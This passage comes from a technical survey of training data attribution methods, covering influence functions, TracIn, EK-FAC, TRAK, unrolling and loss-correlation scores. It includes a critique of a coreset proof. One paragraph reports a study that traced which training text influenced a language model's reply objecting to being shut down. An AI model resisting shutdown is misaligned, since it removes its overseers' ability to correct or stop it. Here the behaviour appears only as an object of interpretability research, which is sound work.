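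The reversal comes from the other training examples. The loss is steep in u because changing u worsens the predictions on many of them. A step on F moves mainly u, and later steps on the other examples move it back. With a learning rate of 0.1, each later step leaves 60% of a change in u and 97.5% of a change in v, so after ten steps less than 1% of the change in u remains, compared with 78% of the change in v. A step on G moves mainly v, so its effect lasts. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

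They also trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and computed the influence of the training images on a test image of a 7. When they left out the Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images is at least zero and the labels alone decide the sign of the influence. In fact, many of the training 7s were harmful.

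### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H is invertible. Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss, which has at most one minimum and curves upwards in every direction. Regularised logistic regression has such a loss. With deep networks, training usually doesn't reach a minimum, and H usually isn't invertible.

Engineers often stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of the average loss is then nonzero, and the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions. Large networks also have many sets of parameters that fit the training data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions. In the two-parameter example, a curvature of zero in v would require dividing by zero, and a curvature of −0.25 would make both F and G appear harmful.

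The usual fix is *damping*, which adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang used it on a small convolutional network that had not converged, and the predicted effects of removing each of the 100 most influential images still had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured effects. They measured each effect by continuing training from the existing parameters without that image, which is easier to predict than the effect of retraining from scratch.

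Damping also changes the scores. Any λ above about 1.6 puts F back in first place, because a large λ outweighs the differences in curvature and leaves a rescaled gradient inner product. The choice of λ can therefore determine whether an influence function ranks examples more like the classical formula or more like TracIn.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) accept that the damped score measures a different quantity. They use the *proximal Bregman response function*, which gives the best parameters for an objective that puts extra weight on z but penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training data and movement away from its current parameters. With no extra weight, the current parameters are already the best, whether or not training converged. The resulting formula replaces H with the *Gauss–Newton Hessian*,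 which ignores the curvature of the network's outputs as a function of its parameters. For the usual losses, this matrix never has negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

This makes the method mathematically sound, but the quantity it estimates is further from the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss cases where an example changes how the network organises its computation, because it is limited to solutions near the current one.

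TracIn doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of its loss, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian. Pruthi and colleagues present this as its main conceptual advantage. It also counts gradients from earlier in training. By the end, a network may fit a photograph so well that its gradient is almost zero, so influence functions usually give it a small score even if it mattered a great deal at the start. However, TracIn doesn't track how later training steps alter the effects of earlier ones. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) call its connection to the effect of removing data "unclear". A high score shows that training steps on an example lowered the held-out loss at the time, but training on the other examples might have lowered it just as much if that example had been removed.

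### Making the curvature manageable

A network with 5 million parameters has a Hessian with 25 trillion entries, so inverting it directly is impractical. Koh and Liang approximated H⁻¹ g(q) with an iterative method, then took its dot product with each training gradient. This requires only one approximation per query, but each one can take thousands of iterations.

*EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the Hessian per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights for one input is the product of two short lists, the layer's inputs and the gradient with respect to its outputs. EK-FAC assumes the two lists are statistically independent, so it can replace the block with two small tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a block of a trillion entries, but the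 two tables have only 2 million entries in total. Inverting the tables gives the inverse of the approximate block. The eigenvalue correction then makes the approximation more accurate by measuring the curvature along each of its main directions.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel with the computer Hal and a story about a man trying to survive in a desert. The calculation covered only some of the model's layers and a fraction of its training text, so passages with greater influence may exist.

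*TRAK* (2023) shrinks the gradients instead. It approximates the trained network by a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions of entries to a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. This makes the curvature table small enough to invert. In the paper's example of a network with 300 million weights, projecting to 1,024 dimensions would take a matrix of over a terabyte, so the software generates the matrix in blocks. Finally, TRAK averages its results over several trained models.

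Projecting gradients into too few dimensions can make influential examples hard to distinguish from unrelated ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that projection from d dimensions to k can shrink a truly influential example's score to about k/d of its original value. The scores of unrelated examples may shrink less, so a small k can narrow the gap between the two.

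### Following the run to its end

*Unrolling* traces a change through the actual training run, so it doesn't need to assume that training reached a minimum. Giving z slightly less weight at one step shifts the parameters slightly, and every later step shrinks or stretches that shift according to the curvature at the time. The effect on the final parameters is the sum of what remains of the shifts from every step that used z. The exact calculation needs the parameters from every step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest network anyone had done it on had about 300,000 parameters.

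Their approximation, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradients and curvature stay constant within each. Their main experiments used three segments and six checkpoints, with EK-FAC for the curvature. SOURCE can also estimate how data from an early stage of training affects a model that later trained on something else, an effect that an ordinary influence function cannot isolate.

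With a single segment, SOURCE is nearly the same as an influence function with damping λ = 1/(η × number of steps). The damping that others tune by hand thus corresponds to the length of training, and shorter runs mean heavier damping.

This helps explain the disagreement over F and G. If their gradients and the curvature stayed constant and the learning rate were 0.1, unrolling would rank F first in any run of up to eight steps and G first in any longer run. The gradient inner product gives the correct ranking for very short runs, and the influence function gives the correct ranking in the limit of a very long one. Consistent with this, Bae and colleagues found that TracIn predicted the effects of retraining better than influence functions did for networks trained for only three epochs, although influence functions had done better on networks closer to convergence.

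### Use on language models

Most recent work applies these methods to language models, often in modified forms. *LESS*, a version of TracIn for choosing fine-tuning data, replaces the dot product with cosine similarity. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that this stops long answers from dominating through the size of their gradients. LESS then keeps the top 5% of the training pool. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies TracIn to reinforcement learning, where the training examples are the model's own outputs.

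Researchers also use EK-FAC to study where a model's traits come from. *Concept Influence* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models, using queries that show a trait such as "evil", and estimates the curvature from 5,000 training examples by default. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses it to find sentences that help a model learn grammar. As a shortcut, it estimates the curvature from the words that actually came next in the text instead of words sampled from the model's predictions. In a preliminary check, the two versions ranked sentences almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

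Most of these tools compute gradients in a separate pass after training, although Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, records compressed gradients during training itself.

Even if two approximations give similar rankings, neither necessarily finds the right data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this more directly with GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed all sentences with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and compared a model trained without those sentences to one trained with them. The comparison showed which test items the model got right only when it had seen such sentences. They then tested whether three methods would identify the removed sentences as influential: a gradient similarity like TracIn's, a simplified relative of EK-FAC, and TrackStar, which estimates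 curvature from compressed gradients.

On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property in question. Some of the sentences without it may still have been ranked correctly, since a model can learn a rule from indirect evidence. But a high score alone is not enough to establish what the model learned from a sentence.

### What a loss record leaves out

Gradient methods estimate the effect of a step on one example alone, while a loss record shows only the combined effect of the steps on all the examples. The step on the batch with the training ship and the truck lowered the held-out loss by 0.015 and changed the two training losses as follows.

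| | Change in its own loss | Contribution to the held-out change |
|---|---|---|
| Training ship | −0.0275 | −0.020 |
| Training truck | −0.0150 | +0.005 |

A loss record would contain the first column and the held-out fall of 0.015, but not the second column. The truck's loss also fell by 0.015, even though the truck's part of the step pushed the held-out loss up. The truck's loss fell mainly because the program was training on it, while the held-out loss fell because the training ship pushed it down by more than the truck pushed it up.

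Pruthi and colleagues had the same problem with their ideal form of TracIn and saw "no obvious way" to divide a batch's loss change among its examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that crediting the whole change to every example would not separate those that helped from those that did harm. These comments are about a single batch, but LTC and CLD usually use one loss change per epoch. On CIFAR-10, each of those changes combines the effects of 100 steps and 50,000 images.

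## Whether moving together means helping

In the LTC paper, Nagaraj and colleagues interpret high scores causally. If the losses on a training example and a held-out example fall together, they take this as a sign that learning from the training example improves the network's performance on the held-out one. For CLD, they also offer a proof that training on high-scoring examples works almost as well as training on all the data. Both claims rely on inferring that an example helps because losses move together. This inference can fail, and we cannot tell when it does from the losses alone.

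### Three meanings of "aligned"

Two examples can be aligned or in conflict in three different senses, and each takes a different measurement.

| | Aligned | Conflicting | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss movement | The two losses tend to change together | The two losses tend to change in opposite directions | Correlate the loss changes from one training run |
| Gradients | A small step on one example lowers the loss on the other | A small step on one example raises the loss on the other | Compute both gradients at the same checkpoint |
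| Removal | Training without the example makes held-out performance worse | Training without the example makes held-out performance better | Retrain the model |

The losses on two examples can move together even when neither example helped the other. If two photographs of ships are held out of training, neither can affect the network's loss on the other. But both losses fall when the network learns something about ships from its training images, so the correlation between their loss changes could easily be +0.9. If one of the photographs had been in the training set, the same correlation would have looked like evidence that it helped the other.

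Correlation is also symmetric, so a pair of photographs gets the same score whichever one the network trained on. Gradient inner products are symmetric too, but they describe steps on the two photographs. The loss changes in a training record come from steps on whole batches, most of which contain neither photograph.

This suggests a check that takes only one training run. The program could leave a few thousand randomly chosen images out of every update but keep recording their losses, so these images would have no influence on the network. If they still scored about as high as the images used for training, the score would be measuring resemblance to the held-out data rather than influence.

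Aligned gradients don't guarantee that removing a training example will have an effect either. A training step on either of the two nearly identical frogs described earlier would help with similar held-out frogs, but removing only one of the two has almost no effect.

### Common causes

Two losses can move together because something else moves both. For example, a cut in the learning rate typically lowers the loss on most images at once. Suppose two images have nothing in common, and over 90 epochs the changes in their losses are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected correlation between these changes is zero. If learning-rate cuts lower both losses by an extra 0.3 in two of those epochs, the correlation rises to about 0.83.

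A cause that affects every image equally can still change the ranking. If the noise in one image's loss changes has a standard deviation of 0.06 instead of 0.02, its correlation with the same held-out image is only about 0.54, and it ranks lower just because its loss is noisier.

Subtracting each epoch's average loss change over the whole training set before computing the correlations would remove a shared drop like this one, but not changes shared by only some images. If the last few batches of an epoch happen to contain many ships, the losses on most ships fall, including ships outside those batches. If the network learns to recognise funnels from one training image, the loss falls on every ship with a funnel, so the losses on two other ships with funnels will correlate even if the network learned nothing from either. CLD compares each image with the held-out average for its own class,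 so anything that affects the whole class tends to raise all of that class's scores.

### The argument for CLD

The convergence theorem for CLD is an attempt to get from correlated losses to useful training data by way of gradients. Nagaraj and colleagues consider a coreset in which every example has a score of at least 1 − ε, where ε is close to zero. They assume that each example's gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, and that no gradient is longer than B. They also assume that the average held-out gradient, G, stays within δ of the gradient of the *population risk* R, which is the average loss over all the data the model might meet. If a program then trains on the coreset for T steps of gradient descent, with a learning rate η of at most 1/L, the theorem gives

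min ‖∇R‖² ≤ 2(R₀ − R_inf)/(ηT) + LηB² + (B√(2κ) + δ)²

The left side is the smallest squared length that the gradient of the risk reaches during training. A small value means training came close to a point where the risk is flat. R₀ is the risk at the start, R_inf is its lowest possible value, and κ measures how far the coreset's gradients point away from G. The paper's bound for training on all the data is the same except that it lacks the last term, so the coreset has nearly the same guarantee if κ and δ are small.

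The proof has four parts:

1. Lemma 1: if a training example has a high CLD score, its gradient points in nearly the same direction as G at most steps of the original run.
2. Lemma 2: the gradients stay aligned when a new network trains on the coreset alone.
3. Lemma 3: the average gradient of the coreset is therefore close to the gradient of the risk.
4. Theorem 1: gradient descent on the coreset therefore approaches a flat point of the risk, by a standard argument.

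Corollary 1 then adds the converse claim that a coreset needs near-maximal scores to match the convergence of full-data training.

Lemma 1 is the only part that connects losses to gradients. Let uₜ be the update at step t, gₜ the gradient of the training example just before it, and Gₜ the average held-out gradient at the same moment. The two loss changes are approximately gₜ · uₜ and Gₜ · uₜ. If the correlation is perfect and the constant offset discussed earlier is zero, the first is a positive multiple c of the second at every step, so

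(gₜ − cGₜ) · uₜ = 0

The difference vector gₜ − cGₜ is therefore at right angles to the update. Nagaraj and colleagues assume that the updates are "sufficiently varied", meaning that no fixed nonzero vector is at right angles to all of them. They conclude that the difference vector is zero, so the training gradient is a positive multiple of the held-out gradient. They also argue that a nearly perfect correlation must give nearly aligned gradients, because the quantities involved are continuous.

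The conclusion doesn't follow, because the difference vector can change at every step, and each of these vectors has to be at right angles to only one update.

### A counterexample

Three steps and two parameters are enough to show the problem.

| Step | Update | Training gradient | Held-out gradient | Change in training loss | Change in held-out loss | Cosine of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
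| 1 | (−0.1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.8 |
| 2 | (0, −0.05) | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.8 |
| 3 | (−0.02, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.8 |

At the first step, the training loss changes by 1 × (−0.1) + 3 × 0 = −0.1, and the held-out loss by 1 × (−0.1) + (−3) × 0 = −0.1. The two losses also change by equal amounts at the other two steps, so the correlation is +1 and the offset is zero. The inner product of the two gradients is −8 at every step, and each gradient has length √10, so their cosine is −0.8.

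The updates satisfy the condition in Lemma 1, since no nonzero vector is perpendicular to both (−0.1, 0) and (0, −0.05). The difference vectors (0, 6), (6, 0) and (0, 6) are all nonzero, but each is perpendicular to its own update.

The score here is perfect despite a strong conflict. If the program had taken its first step on the training example alone, with a learning rate of 0.01, the training loss would have fallen by about 0.10 and the held-out loss would have risen by about 0.08.

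The same thing can happen when the gradients change gradually, without the very sharply curved losses needed to make them swing round between steps. For example, the update direction could turn by a right angle over hundreds of small steps. At each step, both gradients could have a component of 1 in the direction opposite to the update, and components of +3 and −3 respectively at right angles to it. The loss changes would still be identical and the cosine between the gradients would still be −0.8, but neither gradient would change abruptly.

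A loss change measures only the part of a gradient that lies along the update. If that part is a fraction a of each gradient's length, the cosine between the two gradients can be anything from 2a² − 1 to 1. In the counterexample a is about 0.32, so the cosine could be as low as −0.8. The inner product is certain to be positive only if a is above about 0.71, which means that both gradients lie within 45 degrees of the direction opposite to the update. For ResNet-18, each step gives one number about a vector with about 11 million entries. The proof uses one loss change per step, whereas the experiments use one per epoch.

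A negative correlation likewise doesn't show that gradients conflict. Suppose the gradients of two examples stay at (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a cosine of +0.6, and the updates are (−0.1, 0.1), (0.05, −0.05) and (−0.02, 0.02). The loss on the first example changes by −0.2, +0.1 and −0.04, and the loss on the second by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.04. The correlation is −1, although a small gradient step on either example would lower the loss on both. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, describe the general case, in which loss changes can oppose each other without opposed gradients if the update lies along the difference between the gradients.

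### From aligned gradients to a good coreset

Even if Lemma 1 were true, the rest of the proof would have gaps. Lemma 2 concerns a network that trains on the coreset and so passes through different parameters from the original. If D is the distance between the two networks' parameters at some step, the lemma gives a cosine of at least 1 − κ, where

κ = ε′ + 4LD/B + 3L²D²/B²

and ε′ is the misalignment left over from Lemma 1. The derivation treats both gradients as if their lengths were close to the maximum B, but a network's gradients on images it has fitted well are much shorter than that. Suppose B is 10, LD is 0.2 and ε′ is zero. Then κ is about 0.08, so the cosine should be at least 0.92. But the assumptions allow a gradient to shift by as much as 0.2 between the two networks, which is enough to reverse one of length 0.1 and bring the cosine down to −1.

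The lemma also gives no limit on D, and Nagaraj and colleagues note that a very small coreset may take the network further from the original run, while a larger one has to include examples with lower scores. Their selection procedure sets no minimum score, so examples in a large coreset may score well below the 1 − ε the theorem requires.

Lemma 3 leaves out the difference in the gradients' lengths. If a training gradient has length a, the held-out gradient has length b, and φ is the angle between them, the squared distance between them is

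(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − cos φ)

The proof replaces this with an upper bound of 2B²κ, which covers only the second term. If two gradients are perfectly aligned and have lengths 4 and 1, κ is zero, so the bound is zero, but the actual squared distance is 9. This can happen even when the CLD score is high, because correlation ignores scale.

The final bound is also weak. For any coreset, the squared gradient of the risk can exceed B² only by as much as the small error δ allows, because no gradient is longer than B. At the largest learning rate in the theorem, 1/L, the term LηB² equals B². At lower learning rates, the alignment term alone reaches B² once κ is 0.5. A strong guarantee therefore requires a small learning rate, a long run and closely aligned gradients.

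### Why high scores are not necessary

In Corollary 1, Nagaraj and colleagues claim that a coreset can match full-data convergence only if its examples have near-maximal scores. They derive this from the theorem, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so a coreset with low scores has a weaker guarantee and can still train a network well.

Two examples with low scores can form a perfect coreset. Suppose the held-out gradient is always (1, 0), and training examples P and Q have gradients of (1, 3) and (1, −3). The gradients of P and Q average to (1, 0), so training on both together follows the held-out gradient perfectly. The table shows the loss changes if the updates in the original run were (−0.1, 0.1), (−0.05, 0.1), (−0.1, −0.1) and (−0.05, −0.1).

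| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Correlation with held-out changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 | |
| P | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.40 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| Q | −0.40 | −0.35 | +0.20 | +0.25 | 0.08 |

P and Q both score about 0.08 because each has a large component that the held-out gradient lacks. Those components cancel in the average. This is also why a large random subset can train a good network without anyone checking its scores. Gradient descent uses the average gradient of the batch or coreset, and the gradients of individual examples can differ greatly from that average.

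### Repairing the argument

The problem with gradient lengths in Lemma 3 is the easiest to fix. If the coreset's average gradient points in the right direction but is too long or too short, the effect is similar to changing the learning rate. A similar guarantee, with a different rate of convergence, should therefore hold if the ratio of the two lengths stays within fixed limits. Fixing Lemma 2 would require a limit on how far the two networks drift apart, or direct measurements of alignment during training on the coreset.

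Lemma 1 needs a stronger assumption, such as that both gradients stay nearly fixed until the updates have covered every direction in which they differ. The difference vector would then be fixed, and the argument would work for that stretch of training. In a model with millions of parameters, this is plausible only if the gradients differ in relatively few directions.

Fixed gradients also make it possible to say exactly what the correlation measures. If g and G don't change, the covariance between their loss changes is

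gᵀ Σ G

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the updates, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The gradient inner product is what remains, up to a constant, if the updates vary equally in all directions. Ordinary training doesn't do this. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) presents evidence that the gradient settles mostly into a small, slowly changing set of directions in which the loss is steepest in curvature. Loss changes therefore say little about how two gradients compare in the other directions.

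Photographs F and G from the discussion of influence functions show how this weighting can change which example ranks first. If the variance of the updates in each parameter is proportional to the curvature there, F's loss changes have a correlation of almost 1 with the held-out changes, and G's have a correlation of about 0.69. The influence function ranked G first because it divides by the curvature, whereas the correlation gives more weight to directions of high curvature. Even when correlated losses reflect aligned gradients, ranking by correlation can favour examples whose effects later training would undo.

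The most direct fix is to compute inner products between gradients for a few hundred randomly chosen pairs at several checkpoints. This would show how often their signs match those of the correlations, and would take a small fraction of the compute needed for every pair. Another option is to choose the parameter changes deliberately, as some methods do, instead of relying on the updates that training happens to produce.

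### When the inference is reasonable

Gradient measurements give some support to comparing images within a class. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) studied how a small gradient step on one example changes the loss on another. They call two examples stiff if the step lowers both losses, or equivalently, if their gradients have a positive inner product. They froze networks at different stages of training and computed either the sign of the inner product or the cosine between the gradients for pairs of images, usually drawn from about 500 images for datasets with ten classes and about 3,000 for those with 100.

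Early in training, a step on one image helped only images of the same class. Later, stiffness within classes stayed high and stiffness between classes rose. On CIFAR-100, stiffness between related classes was higher than the average between classes, although the network was trained only on the individual class labels. Once the networks began to overfit, stiffness within and between classes fell towards zero, so a step that lowered the loss on one image no longer consistently helped others, even in the same class.

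Before overfitting, a training image of a ship and a held-out one probably have a positive inner product, which makes CLD's practice of comparing images within a class safer. But for the same reason, positive scores within a class will often coincide with positive inner products even if the score can't tell one ship from another. Late in training, the inner products may be close to zero while a learning-rate cut still moves the losses together.

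Fort and colleagues also found that stiffness was very similar whether they took both images from the training set, both from the held-out set, or one from each. Gradient alignment, like correlated loss, therefore depends mostly on what the network has learned about the two images and little on whether it trained on them.

The inference is strongest for two examples with nearly the same content and the same label. Their gradients are nearly equal, so their losses move together because a step on either helps the other. It's also reasonable to use low scores to choose images for someone to inspect, because a misleading score wastes only a little time. A score is much weaker evidence that a particular training image caused a particular error, because that depends on that pair's gradients and on what retraining would do.

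### Images that pull against each other

Some losses do move in opposite directions because their gradients are opposed. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. They tracked each training image's loss and, at a given step, picked out the images whose losses had just risen or fallen the most. They sorted these by eye and found pairs of groups whose losses moved in opposite directions.

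One pair consisted of planes and other objects, both against a blue sky. Early in training, the network relies heavily on the sky because it has not yet learned the subtler features that distinguish planes from birds. A step that strengthens the link between sky and planes lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the birds, and the next step does the reverse. Wheels and headlights had a similar effect on cars and trucks. *WiT* (2026) describes a related pattern in image generation, where otherwise comparable samples had more strongly opposed gradients when their targets differed more.

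Two groups that conflict in this way can both be good training data. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that the swings help the network stop relying on the sky. When the sky feature raises the loss on the birds, their gradients grow and push the network to use that feature less. In a network trained with a learning rate too small to produce the swings, the features behind the conflict kept growing. Removing all the birds in front of a blue sky would end the conflict, but the network might then label every object in the sky as a plane. The birds would therefore improve performance on held-out data even though their loss movements and gradients conflict with those of the planes.

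The pattern was less regular with stochastic gradient descent, which practitioners normally use. In a different network trained with batches of 128, the losses of the paired groups still often swung in opposite directions, but they did not swing at every step and sometimes moved the same way. This is expected, since a batch may contain more of one group than the other. With both training methods, the loss rose on about half of all training images at each step. It is therefore common for one image's loss to rise while another's falls, and only a pattern over many steps suggests a lasting conflict.

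These swings can strongly affect a correlation while contributing little to learning. They occur along directions of high curvature. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) found that, after a period of ordinary training, the training loss stopped falling when updates were confined to the directions of highest curvature, but kept falling as usual when they were confined to all the other directions. *BSFA* (2025) similarly reports that rescaling the updates in the high-curvature directions hardly changed the overall speed of convergence, while rescaling them in the other directions changed it markedly.

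Large loss changes dominate a Pearson correlation, so a plane's score may depend heavily on whether it shares a prominent feature, such as a blue sky, with the held-out planes whose losses swing the most. Recording the loss once per epoch misses most of the individual swings, but each recorded loss still depends on the latest one.

Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that future work could find these groups automatically, either by correlating losses over time or by comparing gradients. The two approaches might well find the same groups for large, recurring conflicts like the one over the sky, but the counterexamples show that they can disagree on other pairs.

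### Conflict in language models

Mircea and colleagues found that as language models train, it becomes much more common for the losses on different tokens to change in opposite directions. They studied models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and measured how much the loss changes on individual tokens cancel out. If the loss on one token falls by 3 and the loss on another rises by 2, the total movement is 5 but the net fall is 1, so the cancellation is 80%.

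Early in training, the average loss of these models abruptly began to fall more slowly. During this slowdown, the models were still changing their predictions a great deal, since the average size of the changes on individual tokens fell by only a third. But worse predictions on some tokens increasingly cancelled out better predictions on others. This cancellation rose from about 50% to 95%, which on its own would make the overall improvement ten times smaller.

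Mircea and colleagues also tested an approximation used in the CLD proof, which treats a loss change as the gradient times the update. They evaluated models at small intervals along their next update and compared the actual loss changes with those predicted from the slope at the start. After the slowdown, the correlation was close to 1, so the approximation seems reasonable for single steps in these models. The proof's inference from that product back to the whole gradient still fails. Opposed gradients accounted for most of the cancellation, and the direction of the update accounted for less. This result covers all the tokens together, so a particular pair with opposed loss changes may not have opposed gradients.

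Cancellation was also lower when Mircea and colleagues measured loss changes over more steps. A conflict that is clear from one step to the next may therefore be faint or absent when the loss is recorded only once per epoch.

Conflict can also depend on the run. *GRAIN* (2026) compared two runs that fine-tuned the same language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random seed, but one succeeded and the other failed. At each step, the program split the batch at random into two groups and compared their gradients. The two gradients opposed each other and nearly cancelled out in 43.2% of the steps in the failed run, against 12.4% in the successful one. Because the groups were random, this conflict can't have come from a lasting difference between two kinds of data. A pair of examples that appears to conflict in one run may not do so in another,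 which is another reason to compute scores from several runs.

Gradients can be similar overall and still push most parameters in opposite directions. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients from differently worded prompts for the same task in two Llama models. The average cosine between the gradients was about 0.54, but the prompts pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the trainable parameters in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one. Whether the losses on two such prompts move together at a given step therefore depends on which parameters the update changes most.

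### Splitting loss changes by direction

A single loss change can hide this kind of disagreement because it adds up the effects of moving in every direction. Suppose an update is (−0.1, −0.1) and two examples have gradients of (3, −2) and (−2, 3). The losses on both fall by 0.1. For the first example, movement in the first parameter lowers the loss by 0.3 and movement in the second raises it by 0.2. For the other example, the two effects are swapped. The total changes match even though the two gradients have opposite signs in each parameter.

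*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that separates these contributions. At a series of checkpoints, POLCA finds the directions in which the average loss has the highest curvature. For each example and each direction, it then multiplies the example's gradient along that direction by the distance the model moved along it, and adds a correction for curvature. This gives each example a separate loss trajectory along each direction. Examples whose trajectories have a similar shape along one direction may depend on the same skill.

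They tested the method on a small language model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, and they wanted to see whether grouping the output digits by their loss trajectories would separate these cases from the rest. They recorded the losses on 5,000 output digits every 20 training steps and tried four versions of the trajectories. For each version, the table gives the highest share of carrying cases in any group.

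| Trajectories used for grouping | Highest share of carrying cases |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.51 |
| Loss changes | 0.52 |
| Loss changes split by individual parameter | 0.79 |
| Loss changes split by POLCA's directions | 0.97 |

Grouping by ordinary losses largely recovered the position of each digit in the answer, because the model learned the positions at different times, but it didn't recover carrying. Kangaslahti and colleagues used clustering rather than correlation with held-out data, so this doesn't directly test LTC or CLD. But it shows that two examples can have similar loss changes, which both scores use, while depending on different skills.

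They also trained a somewhat larger model on English Wikipedia and found opposed groups. Along one direction, the model's loss fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose on similar-looking phrases with another function, such as items in a list. The ordinary losses on both groups declined smoothly, with no sign of this conflict.

POLCA has its own limitations. The experiments used models with 9 million and 40 million parameters, and with larger models, calculating curvature and saving frequent checkpoints would take a lot of computation and storage. A direction of high curvature may also combine several skills. Before grouping the examples along each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded those whose loss had risen along it, on average about half of them in both experiments. The main drawback for anyone choosing between attribution methods is that POLCA requires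 gradients for individual examples, which loss-based scores are designed to avoid.

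## Attribution from losses under deliberate variation

Losses can support causal claims about training data if the source of their variation is known. An ordinary loss record mixes the effects of many causes. Some methods also record which examples were in each batch, so they can compare steps that used an example with steps that didn't. Others make many slightly different versions of a trained network and measure which losses vary together across them.

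### Regressing losses on batches

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, fit a small model that predicts the loss on one held-out example q from the sequence of training batches:

Lₜ(q) = α(cₜ) · Lₜ₋₁(q) + β(cₜ)

Here cₜ is the batch at step t, and each training example i has two fitted numbers, Aᵢ and Bᵢ. The factor α(cₜ), the sum of Aᵢ over the batch, multiplies the loss, and β(cₜ), the sum of Bᵢ over the batch, is added to the result.

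The proportional part lets the model represent redundancy. Suppose each batch holds one image, and two nearly identical frog images both have A = 0.5 and B = 0. Whichever comes first cuts the loss on a held-out frog image from 2.0 to 1.0, and the other cuts it from 1.0 to 0.5. Removing one raises the final loss by 0.5, but removing both raises it by 1.5. A method that gives each example one fixed contribution can't reproduce both increases.

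Guu and colleagues estimate A and B by linear regression with a penalty on large values. When each batch contains one example, they compare the held-out loss before and after every step that used example i. Examples appear in random order, so over enough steps, a cut in the learning rate is no more likely to coincide with one example than with another. If α is fixed at 1, Bᵢ is the average change in held-out loss over the steps that used i. This is the ideal form of TracIn, apart from its sign and scale. For larger batches, the regression compares batches with different members to divide each loss change among the examples.

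The regression has 2n unknowns for each held-out example, so it needs at least 2n training steps, with the held-out loss recorded before and after each one. For CIFAR-10 in batches of 500, that is 100,000 steps, or 1,000 epochs. Guu and colleagues report that 20n to 60n steps were more than enough, but their runs match that range only if each appearance of an example in a batch counts as a separate step. Their smaller experiments, for example, used 20 runs of 64 steps on a pool of 100 examples, which is 1,280 steps, or about 13n.

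They tested the method on fine-tuned language models. Each of the smaller experiments had 32 runs, each on 64 examples drawn at random from the pool. They used 20 runs to fit the predictive model, two to set the penalty and ten to test it. For each test run, the predictive model was given only the order of the batches and the starting loss on each test example, and it predicted the rest of the loss curve. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses for T0, a model with 3 billion parameters, when fine-tuning changed only a small part of it. In COPA the model chooses the more plausible continuation of a sentence, and in RTE it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

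| | COPA | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| TracInCP, using every step | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Simfluence with α fixed at 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Full Simfluence | 0.89 | 0.89 |

When fine-tuning changed the whole model, the full version scored between 0.38 and 0.81, depending on the task and model.

These correlations measure how well a simulator ranks the test examples within a run. Some test examples are probably hard in every run, so a simulator could score well by learning each one's usual loss curve, even if it captured little about which training examples mattered. A baseline that predicted each test example's average curve from past runs would show how much the batch information adds, but the comparison doesn't include one.

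Simfluence also can't handle training examples that were absent from the earlier runs. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, address this with GPTfluence, which calculates A and B from the text of the two examples. A fixed encoder turns each example into a list of numbers, and learned projections of the two lists give the influence of one example on the other. The update can also use the last k losses instead of only one:

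Lₜ(q) = α₁(cₜ) · Lₜ₋₁(q) + … + αₖ(cₜ) · Lₜ₋ₖ(q) + β(cₜ)

Chai and colleagues collected data from over 350 training runs on Pythia language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When they instruction-tuned the largest model on a mixture of tasks, GPTfluence had an average rank correlation of 0.98, against 0.88 for Simfluence and 0.71 for TracInCP. When they fine-tuned on one task at a time, GPTfluence and Simfluence were almost equal, at 0.933 and 0.931.

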